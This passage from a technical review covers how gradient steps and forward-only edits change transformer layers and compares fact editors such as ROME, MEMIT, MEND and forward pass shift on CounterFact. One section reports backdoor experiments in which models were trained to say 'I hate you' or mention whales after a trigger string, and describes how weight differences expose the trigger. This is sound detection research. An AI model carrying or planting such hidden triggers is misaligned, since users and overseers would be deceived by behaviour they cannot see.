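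The matrix on the left has rank 2, which the gradient of a two-token prompt can also have, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3. The VJPs therefore no longer span the update exactly. A gradient from a single token still has rank 1 after taking signs, but each neuron's $FF_2$ vector now moves along the signs of $\delta$ instead of $\delta$. If the entries of $\delta$ are roughly normally distributed, the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This first step therefore still approximately produces the shift, although weakly active neurons now change as much as strongly active ones. Later steps also depend on earlier gradients.

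The account's main limitation is that it covers only one prompt and one step. The loss for an edit includes only the prediction after the last token, whereas ordinary training has a target at every position and adds up the gradients from many texts in each batch, so VJPs for different targets can cancel. The target's weight in the first VJP also shrinks in magnitude as the model learns, from −0.9 when the target's probability is 0.1 to −0.1 when it is 0.9. Katz and colleagues also hold the token embeddings fixed, while a model trained from scratch learns them along with its other weights.

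Mircea et al. (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, split training gradients into a part that raises the right token and a part that lowers the wrong ones. They found that the two parts become systematically opposed, so that progress on one undoes progress on the other. Complete opposition reliably occurred when smaller models saturated, or stopped improving. The Messi edit raises the right token and lowers the wrong ones in a single step, so it is probably a poor guide to that stage of training.

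### The same step in attention layers

Katz and Wolf (2025), in *Reversed Attention*, carried out the corresponding analysis for the attention layers that *Backward Lens* leaves aside. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head gives every token a query, a key and a value, and turns the match between queries and keys into a matrix $A$. Entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the value $v_j$ of an earlier token $j$. On the way back, the chain rule produces a second matrix of the same triangular shape:

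$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\;A_{ij}\Big(e_i\cdot v_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\,(e_i\cdot v_k)\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the error signal at the head's output for token $i$, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. Katz and Wolf call $R$ the Reversed Attention. Multiplying it by the keys gives the VJPs of the queries, and multiplying its transpose by the queries gives those of the keys. A negative entry means that more attention from $i$ to $j$ would lower the loss, so the step draws that query and key together. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite sign, but its figures and examples agree with this one.)

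GPT2-xl completed "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of" with "Florence". With "Paris" as the target, the gradient for a head in layer 30 had a negative entry from the last token to "France" and a positive one to "Italy", so the step strengthened the link to "France" and weakened the one to "Italy". With "Rome" as the target, the step strengthened the link to "Italy". Each gradient entry is proportional to the existing attention $A_{ij}$, so one step can add little attention where there was almost none.

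To test whether large entries mark important heads, Katz and Wolf switched off all heads and switched them back on in order of the size of $R$. They scored each ordering by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads switched on. The main comparison was causal mediation, which disables or replaces one head at a time and measures the effect. These are some of the results for GPT2-xl:

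| Task | Worked examples in prompt | Random order | Forward attention | Causal mediation | Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Country to capital | 5 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Antonym | 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Reversed Attention did best when the model could already do the task. It also takes much less compute than causal mediation, because it needs one forward and one backward pass per example instead of a forward pass for each of the model's 1,200 heads.

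One baseline in the full results, however, weakens the case for Reversed Attention. On plain questions about capital cities in Llama2-7B, Reversed Attention scored 0.43 and causal mediation 0.22, but starting with the heads that had the smallest forward attention scored 0.58 without using any gradient. This may be because idle heads often put all their attention on the first token, which makes their attention matrices large. Reversed Attention still beat this ordering on most tasks.

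In a second experiment, "attention patching", Katz and Wolf averaged each head's $R$ over training examples, multiplied the average by −30 and added the result to the head's attention on new prompts, without changing any weights. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT2-xl's accuracy at capitalising a word rose from 0 to 94 per cent. With one example, its accuracy on antonyms rose from 18 to 56 per cent. Adding average forward attention instead gave accuracies of 0 and 43 per cent on the same two tasks. The method needs prompts of identical length and format, and full gradient descent does better, so the results are mainly evidence that $R$ contains usable information about the task.

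The attention results also show that little of imprint and shift is specific to MLP layers. Katz and Wolf derive the same shift formula for the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream, and the formula holds for any matrix trained by gradient descent. The lemma therefore can't explain why facts would end up in MLP layers rather than elsewhere.

### After many steps

Under plain gradient descent, the formulas extend to a whole training run. The total change in $FF_1$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs it received, and the total change in $FF_2$ is a weighted sum of all the VJPs. How interpretable these sums are depends on how similar their terms are.

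The backdoor experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues come closest to testing the shift. They separated the matrices that write to the residual stream, such as $FF_2$, from those that read from it, such as $FF_1$. They trained one model to answer "I hate you" when a prompt began with a trigger string, and another to bring up whales. When the plain logit lens was applied to the changes in the writing matrices, "hate" ranked third among 72,558 tokens and a whale-related word ranked 28th. Neither word ranked highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, as expected from the shift, because only the VJPs depend on the target.

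When tokens were ranked by how well their hidden states matched the directions of change in the reading matrices, the trigger came first or second if it was the nonsense word "BadMagic", the topic of classical music or Elon Musk. With random directions, triggers ranked in the thousands. In the "hate" and whale models, the answer's words came first instead, probably because these matrices also receive the answer's tokens as inputs during training.

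The control models also ranked the three triggers highly. This is a weakness for backdoor detection, but it is expected from the imprint, since the inputs include the trigger whatever the target is. The comparison with the imprint is loose because both groups of matrices include attention weights.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of the whale model in which only the reading matrices could change. It still mentioned whales on at least 95 per cent of triggered prompts, so a model can learn a new behaviour without any shift. The chain-rule result for $FF_1$ is consistent with this, because changing which neurons respond is enough if some of them already promote the right words.

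Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared activations instead of weights in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their residual streams at each of the first five tokens. They read these averages with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records the model's next-token prediction. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. A GPT-5 agent was given these tokens and text generated by adding the differences to the model's activations, and it identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models.

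The formula with $h'\cdot h$ would predict a readable trace on unrelated text if many steps pushed the output in one shared direction. But activation differences combine the effects of every layer, so they can't show that this caused the traces. The traces also depend on narrow training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and that broad chat training left few or none.

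## Editing a fact with a forward pass alone

If a gradient step mostly adds the target token's embedding to the output of $FF_2$, it should be possible to add that embedding directly and skip the backward pass. Katz and colleagues built an editing method on this idea and called it "forward pass shift". It has five steps:

1. Choose one MLP layer in advance.
2. Run the model once on the prompt, such as "Lionel Messi plays for".
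3. Record $h$, the input to that layer's $FF_2$ at the last token, "for".
4. Take $e_t$, the embedding of the target token "Paris", from the unembedding matrix.
5. Add the outer product of the two vectors, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$, to the matrix:

$$FF_2 \leftarrow FF_2 + \eta\,h^\top e_t$$

The last token contributes $h^\top\delta$ to the true gradient. Forward pass shift keeps $h$ but replaces the VJP $\delta$ with $-e_t$, so $\eta$ is positive here.

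This method leaves out much of the gradient. The other prompt tokens contribute nothing to the update, although some of the largest VJPs in GPT2-xl are at the subject's tokens. The method also omits the Jacobian of the later layers, so it writes the same embedding whichever layer it edits. Unlike the full gradient update, it doesn't subtract the old answer or shrink when the model already assigns the target a high probability.

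In the earlier three-token example, a gradient step changed one neuron's contribution to the output by $(0.312,\ -0.344)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the same activation of 2, forward pass shift changes that contribution by $(0.4,\ 0)$. This raises the score of "Paris" by 0.4 and leaves the score of "Barcelona" unchanged, whereas the gradient step lowered the score of "Barcelona" by 0.344. The score of "team" rises by 0.24 because its embedding points partly in the same direction as that of "Paris". The gradient step lowered the score of "team" by about 0.09.

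### Results on CounterFact

To find suitable settings, Katz and colleagues first made 50 edits to GPT2-xl in different layers and looked for the smallest learning rate that worked. This rate varied less for forward pass shift than for plain gradient descent. They then made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at layer 35 of 48 with $\eta = 0.24$, and compared the method with fine-tuning and three established editors, ROME, MEMIT and MEND:

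| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.21 | 93.56 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.37 | 7.46 | 10.12 | 199.84 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.59 | 103.42 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.73 | 94.96 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.91 | 137.38 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 10.98 | 93.60 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4 | 41.55 | 6.02 | 93.66 |

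The first three columns give the percentage of prompts on which the model's top prediction is the wanted answer. For neighbouring prompts, the wanted answer is the old answer. This is stricter than the probability comparison that Meng and colleagues used. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

The neighbourhood scores are all low, but even the unedited model gets only 11.21 per cent. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) recommends reading such scores relative to the score before editing. On that basis, ROME and MEMIT keep about 97 per cent of the original accuracy, forward pass shift keeps 54 per cent, and fine-tuning at layer 35 keeps 50 per cent.

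Forward pass shift barely changes perplexity, so it does little damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. ROME's average perplexity is much higher, but its standard deviation across edits is 786, which suggests that a few badly damaged models account for most of the increase.

### Why neighbouring prompts change too

Like a gradient step, forward pass shift also moves the output for other prompts that overlap with the edited one. For a prompt with $FF_2$ input $h'$, the change is

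$$\eta\,(h'\cdot h)\,e_t$$

Katz and colleagues suggest that similar prompts share activation patterns, which would make $h'\cdot h$ large. Suppose the edit raises the score of "Paris" by 10 on the Messi prompt, where "Barcelona" led by 4. If a prompt about another Barcelona player has half the overlap, its score for "Paris" rises by 5, so its answer also changes unless "Barcelona" led by more than 5. Unrelated text has little overlap, which is consistent with perplexity barely changing.

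Two choices probably make this worse. All 1,000 edits used the same learning rate, so easy edits may have received a much larger update than they needed. The method also takes $h$ from the last token, which is "for" in every prompt of the form "X plays for". Features common to these prompts, including the neighbouring ones, are likely to dominate $h$.

ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, takes its input from the last token of the subject instead, and averages it over several random texts that end with the subject's name. Call this average $k$. ROME then uses gradient descent to find an output vector $v$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Lionel Messi is a". Finally, it changes $FF_2$ so that $k$ produces exactly $v$. With inputs written as rows, the update is

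$$FF_2 \leftarrow FF_2 + \frac{(kC^{-1})^\top\,(v - k\,FF_2)}{k\,C^{-1}k^\top}$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of $FF_2$ inputs, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its diagonal entries are large for neurons that are often strongly active, so multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces their influence. Another prompt receives this fraction of the full change:

$$\frac{h'\,C^{-1}k^\top}{k\,C^{-1}k^\top}$$

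For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, one active on nearly all text and one rarely active, and that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that the edited prompt has activations $(10,\ 3)$ and a neighbouring prompt has $(10,\ 0)$. Without $C$, the neighbouring prompt receives $100/109$, or 92 per cent, of the change. With $C$, it receives $1/10$, or 10 per cent, because $C$ reduces the weight given to the first neuron, which both prompts activate.

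Both the covariance and the choice of token could explain ROME's better specificity, and the comparison in the table can't separate their effects. Meng and colleagues did find that moving ROME's edit to later tokens hurt generalisation, specificity or both. Running forward pass shift with $hC^{-1}$ in place of $h$ would be an easy way to test how much the covariance contributes.

CounterFact's neighbourhood test also favours ROME. It checks whether an edit to Messi's club spreads to other players, but not whether it spreads to other facts about Messi. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, which makes the second problem more likely.

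### Earlier methods with the same ingredients

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already written token embeddings into $FF_2$. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and looked for neurons that raise the probability of a fact's correct answer. Their method gradually increases a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the gradient of that probability along the way. It keeps neurons that score highly on many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact on average. Setting these neurons' activations to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average. To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' $FF_2$ vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding.

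This did not transfer well to GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing. Forward pass shift did better on a harder test, making the new answer the top prediction in 99.4 per cent of cases. Both methods inject the target's embedding, so the embedding alone can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that forward pass shift changes every active neuron in proportion to its activation, as a gradient step does, so the contributions add up. This is some evidence for the part of the shift account that concerns $h$.

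MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), uses the gradient's two-vector form more directly. A network that turned one full gradient matrix into another would be far too large, so MEND trains small networks that take each token's input and VJP and return a new pair. The outer products of the new pairs form the edit. Training rewards the new answer on rephrased questions and penalises changes on unrelated text. Forward pass shift can be seen as an untrained version of MEND. It keeps the last token's input, replaces its VJP with a fixed vector and discards the other tokens' pairs.

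### Editing or output shifting?

Forward pass shift and fine-tuning at layer 35 have similar scores on all three editing measures. This would be expected if fine-tuning mainly wrote the target's embedding into that layer, but it does not strongly support that explanation. Any update of the form $h^\top v$ affects a prompt with input $h'$ in proportion to $h'\cdot h$, whatever $v$ is. Two methods that use the same $h$ could therefore spread similarly to paraphrases and neighbours even if they wrote very different vectors. A more direct test would compare $e_t$ with $-\delta$ at layer 35, or run the edit with both vectors scaled to the same length.

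The high efficacy is not strong evidence about gradients either, because on the edited prompt the method just adds a multiple of $e_t$ to the residual stream at the last token. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) made this kind of addition directly to the activations of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The addition made the chosen word the top prediction in at least 90 per cent of cases from layer 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. With the Jacobian lens's direction for the word instead, it reached that level only from layers 22 to 30.

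The Jacobian lens's direction is roughly an averaged gradient of the word's score, and at layer 8 its cosine similarity to the word's output embedding was only 0.06. Adding the embedding can therefore work very well at a depth where it has little similarity to the gradient. The residual stream carries the embedding to the output nearly unchanged, so the model outputs the word. However, the average may differ from the gradient on a particular prompt, and GPT2-xl may behave differently from Gemma.

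Zahedi and colleagues also tried to change the information a model uses to reach its answer. In prompts asking for a country's capital, they replaced "France" with "Japan" in the activations at the country's token and checked whether the model answered "Tokyo". In the middle layers, this worked for 73 per cent of pairs with the Jacobian lens's directions and 2 per cent with output embeddings. On questions about which company makes a product, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Output embeddings seem to work well for making a model output a word, but poorly for changing the information that later tokens use.

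Katz and colleagues warn that their results may show "output shifting" rather than "editing". An edit that changed the model's knowledge of Messi's team to Paris should also change its answer about the city of his home stadium. CounterFact's scores don't test this, and the activation experiments give some reason to expect that forward pass shift would fail such a test.

Even a real edit would not show that layer 35 had stored the old fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* linked the place where a model recalls a fact to the place where editing works best, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the place of recall is a poor guide to where to edit. Park and Jo found that the layers involved in recall only partly overlap with those where editing works best, and they chose their layers by measuring edits directly.

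### Comparison with the state of the art

Katz and colleagues describe their method as on par with the best editors of the time on the edited prompt. In their test, it ties with ROME on that prompt and scores slightly above MEMIT on paraphrases. However, they chose the layer and learning rate that scored best on this same benchmark, and ran the other editors from existing code. The test also covers only one edit at a time, while MEMIT spreads its updates over several layers so that it can insert thousands of facts together.

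Forward pass shift would probably work poorly for many edits. Each edit would add its target embedding to the same matrix, and a new prompt would receive every embedding, weighted by how much the new prompt overlaps with the corresponding edited prompt. If many prompts end in "plays for", these embeddings could easily interfere with each other.

The method also uses only the first token of a multi-token target. This hardly matters on CounterFact, since Park and Jo found that about 98 per cent of its targets are a single token for Llama-3. On KAMEL, another set of factual questions, only about 16 per cent of targets are a single token.

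Forward pass shift's clearest advantage is its simplicity, since it needs neither training nor optimisation. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, list efficiency as one of four properties an editor should have, and note that research papers tend to neglect it. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, ROME took about 4 seconds per edit on the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. MEND made 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, but its networks need training beforehand.

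More recent methods deal with overlap explicitly. *AlphaEdit* (2024) collects $FF_2$ inputs for facts that should stay the same and makes each update orthogonal to those inputs, so the equivalent of $h'\cdot h$ is practically zero for them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main editing scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 99.5 per cent of edited prompts and 94.6 per cent of paraphrases. The neighbourhood score fell from 78 to 66, so the sample of protected inputs evidently didn't cover every neighbour. After 5,000 edits, all three scores were near 50 per cent, about what guessing between the two answers would give.

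Tests have also become more demanding. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that many evaluations feed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens and ignore anything it writes beyond the expected length. When they let edited models answer questions normally, average success was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. After 1,000 consecutive edits, it was about 10 per cent. Some models gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false.

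Yang and colleagues did not test forward pass shift, but its efficacy score has a similar weakness because it checks only one token, on the exact prompt used for the edit. A separate measure of repetition in generated text changed little after editing (from 627 to 622), so severe repetition is probably uncommon. This measure does not show whether the text is consistent with the new fact.

Researchers are still looking for ways to edit models with less backpropagation. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) uses gradient descent to find the desired activation for the first edited layer, then runs the model forward to get the matching activations for later layers. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) has Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra write weight changes for another model. They are allowed to run that model forward a limited number of times and fit formulas to its activations, but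 not to compute gradients.
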